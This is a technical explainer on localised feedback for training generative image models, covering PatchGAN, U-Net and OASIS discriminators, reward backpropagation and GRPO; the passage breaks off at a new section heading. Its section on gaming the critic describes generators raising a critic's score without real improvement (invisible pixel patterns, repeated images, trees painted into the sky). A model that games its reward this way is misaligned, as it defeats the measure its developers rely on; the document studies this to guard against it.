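# Localised feedback for training generative models, and whether generators can game it

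## What is localised feedback, and how does it reach a generator?

A generative model is a neural network that makes new images, text, video or sound resembling the examples it learned from. A model trained only to imitate examples can still make mistakes, such as painting four apples when the prompt asks for three, or a hand with six fingers. Developers therefore often train the model further, using another model's judgements of its outputs. The model that produces the outputs is the *generator*, and any model whose judgements help to train it is a *critic*. Some critics are *discriminators*, which learn to tell real examples from generated ones. Others are object detectors, which can count the apples, or *reward models*, which learn to score outputs, often from people's choices between pairs of images. The generator then learns to raise that score.

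Most critics return one number for a whole output. *Localised feedback* replaces or supplements that number with separate judgements on parts of the output, such as a patch of an image, a single object, a sentence or a step in a proof. These judgements can show that an image is excellent except for one hand, which a single number can't. How much they help depends on how they reach the generator.

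Critics also differ in whether they keep learning while the generator trains. A *frozen critic* keeps the same weights throughout, so it always gives the same image the same score. This provides a stable target, but it also gives the generator all of training to find images that the critic overrates. A *co-trained critic* keeps learning from the generator's newest outputs and can start to reject images it would have accepted earlier.

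### A critic that learns alongside the generator

The best-known co-trained critic is the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wrote the contest between the two networks as

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real example from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, $z$ is a vector of random noise from a fixed distribution $p_z$, and $G(z)$ is the image that the generator $G$ makes from $z$. $D(\cdot)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its input is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many draws. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$, which pushes its output towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones. The generator affects only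 the second term, and lowers it by making images that get high values from the discriminator.

In practice, training alternates between one or more discriminator updates and one generator update. The best possible discriminator for a given generator outputs $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to prove that the game has a single solution, in which $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$ and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, which real networks don't have. In the same paper, they warn against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then map many different noise vectors to the same image.

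The formula gives the generator almost no signal early in training, when the discriminator easily spots the fakes. Write $D = \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the discriminator's raw score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. The derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$, which is tiny when $D$ is, say, 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$, whose derivative is $1-D$, or 0.99 in the same situation. The factor $1-D$ scales the signal the generator gets from each sample, so the signal is strong when the discriminator confidently classifies the sample as fake and weak when it confidently classifies it as real.

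### Making an image in steps

A GAN's generator makes its image in one pass. Diffusion and flow models, which now dominate image generation, start from pure noise and call the same network many times, removing a little of the noise at each call. A diffusion network commonly predicts the noise itself, while a flow network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy image should move. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as formulations of one continuous process. Researchers train a flow model by mixing a clean image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and teaching the network to predict $\epsilon - x_0$. Generation starts at $t=1$ and moves to $t=0$, subtracting a small multiple of the predicted velocity at each step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model often used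 in this research, takes 40 steps by default. Many of these models operate on a *latent*, a compressed grid of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels, and each cell of the grid corresponds to a place in the picture.

The critic usually sees only the finished image. Its verdict has to find its way back through all the steps that made it.

### Two routes from verdict to generator

Feedback can reach a generator in two ways, which *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for flow models. One is to differentiate through the sampling process. The other is to estimate a policy gradient, the standard tool of reinforcement learning.

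Differentiation is possible when the critic is itself a neural network or some other smooth function. One can then calculate how much its score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. That list of sensitivities is the gradient of the score with respect to the image, and the chain rule of calculus carries it back to the generator's weights. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (2024) gives the formula for a generator that works in steps:

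$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \sum_{t} \frac{dR}{dx_t}\,\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial \theta}$$

$R$ is the critic's score, $\theta$ is the generator's weights, and $x_t$ is the partly finished image at step $t$. Each step contributes the score's sensitivity to $x_t$ multiplied by $x_t$'s sensitivity to $\theta$, and these products are added up. GANs use the same method with only one step, so they need no sum.

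Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used this method to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher with a frozen critic that rates the beauty of images from 1 to 10. They reported that it raised the score more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method. They argue that reinforcement learning "discards useful information" when the critic is differentiable. However, the computer must store or recompute the network's intermediate values for every step, and the gradient can grow out of control because it is multiplied once per step on the way back. Clark and colleagues got the most improvement for the computing time used by differentiating through only the last step. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole process once without gradients and then rerun a few chosen steps with them, so memory use grows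 with the number of chosen steps.

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so the critic can be a program with no useful gradient. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a generator for producing the right number of objects with $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects an object detector counts in the image and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number the prompt requests. Its reward for lettering on signs depended on the number of character edits between the text in the image and the requested text.

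The drawback is that the generator has to learn by trial and error. Reinforcement learning treats each generation step as a random choice and makes the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely. An ordinary flow model makes no random choices after the initial noise, so Liu and colleagues added a calibrated amount of fresh noise at each step and corrected the velocity so that, in theory, the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same. Each step is then a random draw from a bell curve, and the probability of that draw is easy to compute.

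What counts as a high score depends on the prompt, since some prompts are harder than others. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, deals with this by generating a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. The *advantage* of output $i$ is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

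$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose four images of a woman waving score 67, 61, 59 and 53 out of 100. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 5. Each image's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training makes the random choices that produced the first two images more likely and those that produced the last two less likely, in proportion to these advantages. To keep the changes small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to change the probability of any choice much in one update, and a penalty called the KL term discourages drift from the original model.

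Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between scores. Scores of 60.07, 60.01, 59.99 and 59.93 would produce the same four advantages, although the critic can barely tell those images apart and the differences may be noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a related bias, in which the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

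(Papers on reinforcement learning often keep the word "critic" for an auxiliary network that predicts future reward. GRPO does without one, hence the label "critic-free", but something must still score the outputs.)

### What a separate verdict adds

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of an output, or which steps in making it, earned or lost the reward. Plain GRPO does very little of this. When only the final result has a score, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token (word or word fragment) of an answer the same advantage, though it also tries a version that scores each reasoning step, as process reward models do. *Flow-GRPO* likewise applies one advantage to every step and every part of an image. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "spatial uniformity assumption".

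The four images can be used again to show what is lost. The critic now scores each half separately, and the overall score is the average of the two. The second image has a good left half and a malformed hand on the right.

| Image | Left score | Right score | Overall score | Advantage from overall score | Advantage of left half | Advantage of right half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 72 | 67 | +1.4 | +0.19 | +1.21 |
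| 2 (malformed hand) | 76 | 46 | 61 | +0.2 | +1.55 | −1.41 |
| 3 | 52 | 66 | 59 | −0.2 | −0.78 | +0.61 |
| 4 | 50 | 56 | 53 | −1.4 | −0.97 | −0.40 |

The second image's overall score is slightly above average, so GRPO mildly reinforces everything in it, including the bad hand. With two scores, GRPO strongly reinforces the choices that made the left half and discourages the ones that made the hand.

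This works because the noise added at each step is independent from place to place, so the log-probability of a step is a sum of terms $\log \pi_k$, one for each position $k$ in the latent grid. Each term can have its own weight. Leaving aside clipping and the KL term, replacing a single score with local scores changes the update from $\hat{A}\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_k$ to $\sum_k \hat{A}_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_k$. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to give each patch of the latent a separate advantage.

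A generator can still learn from a single score per image. Over thousands of groups, images with bad hands will on average score lower than images with good ones, and the generator can slowly learn the difference. Learning is slow because the score doesn't show which part of the image affected it, so chance differences elsewhere in the picture have to average out first. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe the same problem with the steps of generation, where spreading one final reward evenly over them produces a high-variance training signal.

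When a generator is trained by differentiating through a critic, even a critic with a single output sends a different gradient to every pixel. If the overall score is $R = (R_{\text{left}} + R_{\text{right}})/2$, its gradient is the average of the two halves' gradients. Reporting the half-scores separately therefore doesn't change what a generator learns from differentiating that average, whereas under GRPO the same two half-scores reversed how training treated the hand.

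With differentiation, then, the benefit of separate verdicts must have another source. There are two candidates, and one is the weighting. Suppose a discriminator scores the left half of an image 0.9 and the right half 0.1, with a log loss on each. By the $1-D$ rule, the left verdict pulls on the generator with a strength of 0.1 and the right verdict with 0.9, which concentrates the correction on whatever would make the hand look real. A single verdict of 0.5 on the whole image would pull with a strength of 0.5 on every feature that feeds the score, good or bad.

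The other candidate, probably the more important, is what the critic had to learn. A discriminator trained on whole images needs to find only one giveaway. If background texture gives away every fake, the discriminator doesn't have to learn anything about hands, and the gradient at the hand may then be small or meaningless. Schönfeld, Schiele and Khoreva (2020), in *A U-Net Based Discriminator for Generative Adversarial Networks*, observed that single-verdict discriminators often focus on either global structure or local detail, and designed one that also judges every pixel. A single verdict already produces a gradient across the whole image, and separate verdicts change what that gradient encodes.

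Recent work supports the suspicion that the map from a single score can be a poor guide to faults. Yang, Zhang and colleagues plotted the size of the reward gradient across generated images and found that the largest values were often in regions irrelevant to the prompt. A gradient marks the places where a small change would raise the score, which need not be the places where a person would see something wrong. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compares gradient heatmaps for generated videos. A reward model trained on human preferences often produced diffuse or misplaced maps, while a frozen vision-language model giving feedback along several dimensions produced maps concentrated on the faulty details. These heatmaps come from example videos, so they don't measure how often the pattern holds. The two models also differ in more than the number of dimensions they assess. The paper provides stronger evidence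 by reporting that its own method loses this accuracy without the multi-dimensional feedback.

### Gaming the critic

Every critic stands in for something else, usually the opinion of people who would be too slow and expensive to ask about each image. *Gaming*, which most papers call reward hacking, means raising the critic's score without improving what the critic was meant to measure. The word doesn't imply that the generator intends anything, since training favours whatever raises the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain why gaming tends to appear late in training. At first, higher scores go with better outputs, but continued training pushes the generator towards outputs unlike those the critic learned from, where the score becomes unreliable.

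The test for gaming is whether the training score rises while scores from *held-out judges* (people or models that played no role in training the generator) stay flat or fall. In *Flow-GRPO*, for example, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a generator on one reward, checked its images during training with four automatic quality measures that were not used as the reward, and found little decline.

The test depends on the quality of the judges. In the same experiments, when the reward was a model of human preference and there was no KL penalty, image quality held up but the generator began to produce nearly the same picture repeatedly. A judge that looks at one image at a time would miss this. Clark and colleagues saw a similar collapse with their beauty critic. Automatic judges may also miss the same flaws as the training critic, so human judgements carry more weight. When the critic is co-trained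 with the generator, its score alone doesn't measure progress, because the critic changes too. A perfect GAN generator would score ½ from its discriminator, but so would a poor generator if the discriminator had learned nothing.

An *adversarial perturbation*, known for years from work on image classifiers, is a small change to an input that alters a network's output but not a person's judgement. Such a change can raise an image's score without improving the image. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the score at pixel value $i$, then moving every value by a tiny amount $\delta$ in the direction that increases the score raises it by about $\delta \sum_i |g_i|$. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so the sum can be large even when each change is too small to see.

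Training by differentiation uses the same gradient, but changes the generator's weights rather than individual pixels. Any trick it finds must therefore be one that the generator can reproduce across prompts. Still, nothing in the formula distinguishes a better hand from an invisible pattern that the critic scores highly. Clark and colleagues used their method to produce adversarial examples on purpose, and *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes over-optimisation as typical of direct reward backpropagation. Reinforcement learning doesn't use this gradient, so it can find a weakness only by sampling. That makes precisely tuned pixel patterns harder to find, but offers little protection against cruder tricks, such as a style or composition that the critic scores too highly.

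## How do discriminators judge patches, pixels and classes separately?

Between 2017 and 2020, GAN researchers built discriminators that return a coarse grid of judgements, then one judgement for every pixel, and then judgements tied to *semantic classes*, the kinds of thing in a scene, such as road, sky or traffic lights. Diffusion models have since overtaken the generators in these experiments, so the scores below are out of date. The experiments remain useful because several changed only the discriminator.

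Most of them report one or both of two automatic measures. *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares real and generated images using the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. *Mean intersection over union* (mIoU) measures how closely the contents of a generated image match the requested layout. A segmentation network first assigns a class to every pixel of the image. The score for each class is the area that both the network and the layout assign to that class, divided by the area that either assigns to it. mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes, expressed as a percentage, so the best possible value is 100.

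### A grid of verdicts on patches

PatchGAN, widely used since 2017, is a convolutional network that applies the same small filters at every position, so a single pass scores many overlapping patches. A common version turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a 30-by-30 grid of scores. It has five layers with filters four values wide, and the first three layers each halve the resolution. Each score depends on a square 4 values wide in the last layer's input, which traces back through the earlier layers to squares 7, 16, 34 and finally 70 pixels wide in the image. Neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart, so most pixels contribute to dozens of scores.

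The loss is the ordinary GAN loss averaged over the $n = 900$ positions in the grid:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\log D(x)_{ij}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1 - D(G(z))_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

The discriminator is trained to label every patch of a real image "real" and every patch of a generated image "fake", so the labels don't show which generated patches are faulty. It still learns to locate faults, because the best possible output for a patch depends on how often similar patches occur in real and generated images. A generated patch of plain blue sky looks like thousands of real ones, so the best output is near ½. A patch with a six-fingered hand has almost no real counterpart, so the best output is near 0, and the generator gets its strongest correction there.

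Adding another halving layer widens each patch to 142 pixels, and removing one narrows it to 34. Patch size limits which faults the discriminator can detect. A one-pixel patch could reveal only faults in colour. A 70-pixel patch is large enough to reveal smeared brickwork, but if a face is 150 pixels wide, no patch contains both ears, so the discriminator can't check whether they match. Very large patches bring back the weakness of a single verdict on the whole image. The patch grid also ignores object boundaries, whereas some other discriminators judge each object in its own crop.

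Designers therefore often ran two PatchGANs, one on the full image and one on a half-size copy, where the same 70 pixels cover twice the width. In *You Only Need Adversarial Supervision for Semantic Image Synthesis*, Sushko, Schönfeld and colleagues (2020) tested how much the second one matters when turning a *label map*, a grid that gives the class of every pixel, into a photograph that fits it. The FID was 60.7 with two PatchGANs, but with only one, training collapsed and the FID was 197.

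The gap almost vanished (32.9 against 34.2) when training also included a *perceptual loss*, which rewards the generator for matching a real photograph's features in VGG, a frozen network trained to recognise objects. The patch discriminator's feedback alone was evidently too weak to train a generator for this task, and most systems of the time relied on the perceptual loss.

### A verdict for every pixel

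Schönfeld and colleagues built the discriminator of their U-Net GAN as a U-Net, a two-part network that came from image segmentation. The *encoder* shrinks the image in stages to a small grid that summarises the scene, and scores the whole image as real or fake. The *decoder* enlarges that grid back to full size and scores each pixel, so a 256-by-256 image gets 65,537 scores in total. *Skip connections* copy the encoder's finer features to the decoder, so each pixel's score can draw on both local detail and the rest of the image.

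The generator tries to raise both kinds:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log D_{\text{enc}}(G(z)) + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\log\,[D_{\text{dec}}(G(z))]_{ij}\Big]$$

$D_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder's verdict, $D_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder's map of verdicts, and $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width. (The paper's own formula has a sum over pixels where this one has a mean, but its text describes a mean and gives the two halves equal weight.)

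A discriminator that judges each pixel, unlike one that gives a single verdict, can also be trained to tell the real parts of a mixed image from the generated parts. Schönfeld and colleagues made such images with a technique called CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from a real image into a generated one, or the reverse. A mask $M$ records which pixels are real, so the right answer for each pixel is known. The researchers always label the whole image "fake". Otherwise, they warn, the generator could learn to produce images that look cut and pasted, and the discriminator would accept them.

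A *consistency term* uses the same mixtures. It penalises the discriminator when its map for a mixture differs from what one gets by cutting and pasting its maps for the two original images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \big\| D_{\text{dec}}(\text{mix}(x, G(z), M)) - \text{mix}(D_{\text{dec}}(x), D_{\text{dec}}(G(z)), M) \big\|^2$$

The verdict on a generated eye should thus stay the same when somebody pastes a real mouth below it.

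Schönfeld and colleagues started from BigGAN, a leading GAN of the time, and added these parts one by one. The table gives the median FID of five runs on a dataset of faces and on a dataset of ten kinds of animal.

| Discriminator | FID, faces | FID, animals |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN's, with one verdict | 12.42 | 16.55 |
| With a verdict per pixel as well | 10.86 | 15.86 |
| Also trained on mixed images | 10.30 | 14.95 |
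| Also with the consistency term | 7.63 | 13.87 |

Judging individual pixels accounts on its own for about a third of the improvement on faces and a quarter on animals. Training on mixed images helped BigGAN's original discriminator about as much, so that gain doesn't depend on localisation. The largest single gain on both datasets came from the consistency term, which requires a judgement for each pixel. Per-pixel judgements therefore seem to have helped more by improving the discriminator's training than by giving the generator more detailed feedback.

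The training curves fit this reading. BigGAN's discriminator loss soon fell close to zero, leaving the generator little to learn from, while the U-Net discriminator's loss fell slowly. Schönfeld and colleagues explain that a discriminator has to be right about every pixel to reach an equally low loss on the map.

The two halves also often gave an image conflicting scores. The encoder scored one giraffe with too many legs as realistic, while the decoder's average pixel score was low. For other images, whose patches were plausible but didn't form a coherent animal, the encoder gave the lower score. About 60% of training runs succeeded with either discriminator, so stability didn't improve.

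### A separate channel for each class

A U-Net discriminator applies one standard of realism everywhere, but real asphalt is coarse while car paint is smooth and reflective. In *Semantic-aware Grad-GAN for Virtual-to-Real Urban Scene Adaption*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2018) built a discriminator with a separate standard for each class. Their generator, SG-GAN, is trained to make frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* look like photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled German street scenes. Both sets have label maps, but no photograph matches a particular game frame.

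The design is a small change to PatchGAN. Where the last layer of a PatchGAN outputs a grid with one value per position, the last layer of this discriminator outputs $s$ values per position, one for each class. The label map, shrunk to the size of the grid, then acts as a mask:

$$V_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{s} M_{ijc}\, T_{ijc}$$

$T_{ijc}$ is the value in channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$, and $M_{ijc}$ is 1 if the label map assigns that position to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. At a position labelled "road", only the road channel is kept. $V$ is a grid with one score per position, and the usual GAN loss applies to it (Li and colleagues used a least-squares version). Training therefore adjusts the road channel using only real and generated road, so it learns to tell the two apart. The classes share all the earlier layers, so this is closer to one discriminator that switches between eight final filters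 than to eight separate discriminators.

Li and colleagues merged the 30 classes of Cityscapes into eight so that no class would have too few examples. Buildings, walls, fences, guard rails, bridges and tunnels all became "construction". Merging gives up much of the precision that the design offers, and rare things such as traffic lights are no longer judged separately.

There is little evidence that the class channels improved the images. Li and colleagues removed them in one experiment, but compared the results by eye and give no scores. They point to a faraway traffic light that lost its colour and a sky that came out coarser. In another comparison, 123 online workers chose between versions of the same 500 game frames, and preferred SG-GAN's to those of the earlier system CycleGAN 79.2% of the time. But the workers compared whole systems, and SG-GAN also has a loss that keeps the borders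 between classes sharp, which may explain their preference as much as the discriminator does.

### A discriminator that has to name the class

Sushko and colleagues went further with OASIS, in which the discriminator is given only the image and has to produce the map of class labels itself. Earlier systems for semantic image synthesis, including the then leading SPADE, gave the discriminator the label map as an input alongside the image. A discriminator trained that way can judge images well from texture alone, without using the map.

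The OASIS discriminator is a U-Net that segments the image into $N+1$ classes, where $N$ classes come from the label maps and the last one means "fake". Its output has the size $H \times W \times (N+1)$, and the probabilities at each pixel add up to 1. With the 150 classes of ADE20K, a varied collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, every pixel gets 151 probabilities. The correct answer is the pixel's true class if the image is real and "fake" if the generator made it:

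$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\sum_{c=1}^{N}\alpha_c\sum_{i,j} t_{ijc}\log D(x)_{ijc}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(z,t)}\Big[\sum_{i,j}\log D(G(z,t))_{ij,N+1}\Big]$$

$t$ is the label map, with $t_{ijc}=1$ where pixel $(i,j)$ belongs to class $c$. The generator receives the same map along with noise $z$, and its own loss rewards it when the discriminator assigns each pixel to the class that the map requests:

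$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}_{(z,t)}\Big[\sum_{c=1}^{N}\alpha_c\sum_{i,j} t_{ijc}\log D(G(z,t))_{ijc}\Big]$$

A region of convincing grass where the map requests road therefore scores badly, however realistic the grass is.

The weight $\alpha_c$ is 1 divided by the share of all pixels that belong to class $c$. Suppose a generated image has ten pixels, of which nine should be road and one should be a traffic light, and the whole dataset has the same proportions. The weights are then 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for road and 1/0.1, or 10, for traffic lights. The discriminator gives each road pixel a 0.6 probability of being road. It gives the traffic-light pixel probabilities of 0.2 for traffic light, 0.1 for road and 0.7 for fake.

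| | Nine road pixels together | One traffic-light pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the requested class | 0.6 each | 0.2 |
| Generator's loss without weights | 4.60 | 1.61 |
| Weight | 1.11 | 10 |
| Generator's loss with weights | 5.11 | 16.09 |

Weighting the classes raises the traffic light's share of the loss from about a quarter to three quarters. Without weights, the generator has more to gain from improving the road. If the discriminator were equally sure of both classes, they would contribute equally to the weighted loss, even though the road covers nine times the area of the traffic light.

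The gradient changes in the same way. At each pixel, it pushes up the raw score of the requested class with a strength of $\alpha_c(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. This is the $1-D$ rule from ordinary GANs multiplied by a class weight. The strength is 8 for the traffic-light pixel and 0.44 for each road pixel. At the traffic-light pixel, the gradient also pushes down the raw scores for "fake" and "road", with strengths of 7 and 1, so the generator's correction reflects that the pixel looks mostly artificial and slightly like road.

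In real datasets the weights are far more extreme. The 30 most common classes of ADE20K cover 86.4% of the area and the 30 rarest cover 1.0%. An average-sized class would have a weight of about 35 in the first group and about 3,000 in the second. Weighting doesn't add examples, so the discriminator still has very few real pixels from which to learn the rare classes.

OASIS also has its own version of the consistency term, called LabelMix. A CutMix rectangle may slice through a car and leave half of it real and half generated. LabelMix cuts along the borders in the label map, so each region comes entirely from one image or the other. On Cityscapes, LabelMix improved the FID from 51.5 to 47.7 and the mIoU from 66.3 to 69.3. CutMix raised the mIoU to 67.4 but worsened the FID slightly, to 52.1.

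### What naming the class was worth

Sushko and colleagues compared OASIS with SPADE+, their retrained and somewhat improved version of SPADE. Each cell gives the FID and then the mIoU.

| Dataset | SPADE+ without perceptual loss | SPADE+ with perceptual loss | OASIS without perceptual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 60.7 / 21.0 | 32.9 / 42.5 | 28.3 / 48.8 |
| ADE20K, outdoor scenes | 65.4 / 22.7 | 51.1 / 32.1 | 48.6 / 40.4 |
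| Cityscapes | 61.4 / 47.6 | 47.8 / 64.0 | 47.7 / 69.3 |
| COCO-Stuff | 99.1 / 16.1 | 21.7 / 38.8 | 17.0 / 44.1 |

OASIS did better than SPADE+ everywhere, though their FIDs on Cityscapes were nearly equal, and it didn't need the frozen network that SPADE+ did. The gain came from the discriminator, not the generator, although OASIS's generator also differs from SPADE's. When Sushko and colleagues kept SPADE's generator and replaced only the discriminator, FID on ADE20K fell from 60.7 to 29.0 and mIoU rose from 21.0 to 52.1.

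Their other ablations on ADE20K help show which feature of the discriminator mattered. All four versions below judge every pixel, use no perceptual loss and train the same generator, but they differ in how the discriminator uses the label map.

| Use of the label map | FID | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| As an extra input, with real-or-fake verdicts | 280 | 0.02 |
| Combined with the features in the last layer, with real-or-fake verdicts | 32.4 | 44.9 |
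| As the correct answer, without class weights | 28.3 | 47.2 |
| As the correct answer, with class weights | 29.3 | 51.6 |

The first row is a collapsed run, so its exact values mean little, but it shows that judging every pixel wasn't enough to make training work. The second version, projection, compares each pixel's features with a learned vector for the class that the map specifies, which makes the map much harder to ignore. Projection accounts for most of the improvement from the collapsed run to the final result. Having the discriminator predict the class improved both measures further, by smaller amounts.

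The class weights raised the mIoU by 4.4 points but worsened the FID by 1.0. Nearly all of the benefit went to rare classes. The average score rose from 31.2 to 39.7 for the 30 rarest classes and fell from 69.1 to 68.8 for the 30 most common. Improvements in rare classes barely affect FID, because it treats each image as a whole and these classes fill so little of it.

The mIoU figures may somewhat overstate the realism of OASIS's images, because OASIS trains its generator to make images that one segmentation network can parse, and mIoU measures whether another can parse them. The second network took no part in training, but it may respond to images in similar ways to the first. The gains in FID are better evidence of realism, as are the colours and textures, which were statistically closer to those of real photographs. Sushko and colleagues also report a typical failure, in which objects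 have unnatural-looking colours.

### When the layout gives the fakes away

In semantic image synthesis, every label map comes with a real photograph, so the real and generated images have the same layouts. When game frames are translated into photographs, the layouts of the game frames and real photographs may differ. *Enhancing photorealism enhancement* (Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun, 2021) mapped where each class tends to appear in *Grand Theft Auto V* and in Cityscapes. The top of the image is more likely to contain sky in the game and trees in Cityscapes. The bottom of a Cityscapes image often contains the star-shaped logo on the bonnet of the car that carried the camera.

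A discriminator trained on both sets can use these differences to tell them apart. Suppose trees fill the top of 40% of the photographs and 10% of the game frames, while sky fills the top of 20% of the photographs and 60% of the frames. Even if the generator renders both perfectly, the formula for the best possible discriminator gives a tree at the top a score of 0.4/(0.4+0.1), or 0.8, and sky a score of 0.2/(0.2+0.6), or 0.25. The generator can't make the trees or sky any more realistic, but it can raise its score by painting trees in the sky. Several earlier systems that translated the game into Cityscapes did this, and some also added the star logo.

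The argument applies to any discriminator, whether or not it receives class maps. Maps could make the problem worse, because they give the discriminator a layout that it would otherwise have to infer from pixels. If the map alone is enough to identify a game frame, the discriminator can classify the frame without using the image's appearance, and the generator then learns little about realism.

Richter and colleagues responded by shrinking the discriminator's crops from the 30–50% of an image that was usual at the time to about 7%, which removes most of the information about position. They also matched the crops by content. VGG turns each crop into a list of 512 numbers, and a game crop and a real crop count as a match if the cosine similarity of their lists (1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) exceeds 0.5. Crops of game sky are then paired mostly with crops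 of real sky, which evens out the differences in proportions that had let the discriminator identify fakes.

The effect was measured by comparing VGG features only between regions with similar layouts. VGG's early layers respond to colour and texture, and its later layers to objects and their parts. Smaller distances between the features are better.

| Crops shown to the discriminator | First layer measured | Second | Fourth | Fifth |
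|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 400 pixels wide | 43.80 | 72.95 | 9.50 | 1.94 |
| Random, 256 pixels wide | 10.50 | 52.60 | 9.46 | 2.48 |
| Random, 196 pixels wide | 2.63 | 12.60 | 4.30 | 1.33 |
| Matched, 196 pixels wide | 6.13 | 11.12 | 3.61 | 1.27 |

Most of the improvement came from using smaller crops. Matching the crops brought slight further gains in the later layers, about as large as the reported standard deviations, but made colour and fine texture match less well. The example images support matching more strongly, since trees and stars still appeared with small random crops but not with matched ones.

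The full system did well on metrics, and in 50,000 paired comparisons online workers consistently judged its images more realistic than those of ten alternatives, including the unmodified game. Its discriminator consists of several small networks, each of which judges the image from a different layer of VGG rather than directly from pixels and returns a map of scores. The discriminator also uses class maps, through the projection method. Removing them worsened the distances in the later layers (from 3.61 to 4.94 at the fourth) but improved them in the early layers. Class maps therefore helped the discriminator judge objects once the sampling had reduced the differences in layout.

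Automatic evaluation can go wrong for the same reason as the discriminator. Richter and colleagues point out that Kernel Inception Distance, a relative of FID, largely measures differences in what scenes contain. A generator could get a perfect score by ignoring the game frame and reproducing a Cityscapes photograph. Trees in the sky may therefore improve both the score the discriminator gives and the metric, which makes the metric a poor held-out measure for this task.

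Richter and colleagues' class maps come from a frozen segmentation network. They ran it once on the original game frames and the real photographs, never on the generator's output, and sent no gradient through it. They warn that training the generator against such a network may produce images that are "easy to segment but not necessarily realistic". They give this as a reason for their design but don't test it.

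Sushko and colleagues' experiments with another frozen network, the VGG used in the perceptual loss, offer some indirect support. Adding that loss to OASIS on ADE20K raised the mIoU from 48.8 to 50.8, but the FID worsened from 28.3 to 31.6 and the images became much less varied. They attribute this to the loss favouring standard-looking objects, which are easier for segmentation networks to label. On Cityscapes, however, the same loss improved both the FID and the mIoU.

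OASIS itself puts a segmentation network in the generator's loss, which seems to go against the warning, but this network is the discriminator, so it keeps learning, and it has a class for fakes. If the generator began to produce simplified cars that were easy to label but looked artificial, the discriminator's next updates would train it to label them "fake", a label that a frozen segmentation network doesn't have.

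### Discriminators in current image generators

Image generation now uses discriminators mainly in *distillation*, which trains a fast generator to do in one to four steps what a diffusion model does in dozens. If the fast generator is trained only to match the slow one's outputs as closely as possible on average, it tends to produce blurry images, because the average of several plausible images is blurry. Blur is easy for a discriminator to detect, so adding one pushes the generator towards sharp images. The gradient also passes back through only a few steps, which saves memory. These discriminators often score features from several depths of a large pretrained network, as Richter and colleagues' did with VGG. Where those features form a grid, the discriminator can score each position separately, much as PatchGAN does. Some researchers also use a discriminator's score as a reward in reinforcement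 learning.

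## How can a critic judge individual objects?

OASIS judges every pixel of a street scene, but it doesn't separate one car from the car parked next to it, because both belong to the class "car". The class channels of SG-GAN pool the two cars in the same way. To judge objects one at a time, a critic needs each object's location. Some critics use boxes drawn around the objects to cut each one out of the image before judging it. Others are object detectors, which find the boxes themselves.

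### Cutting objects out of the image

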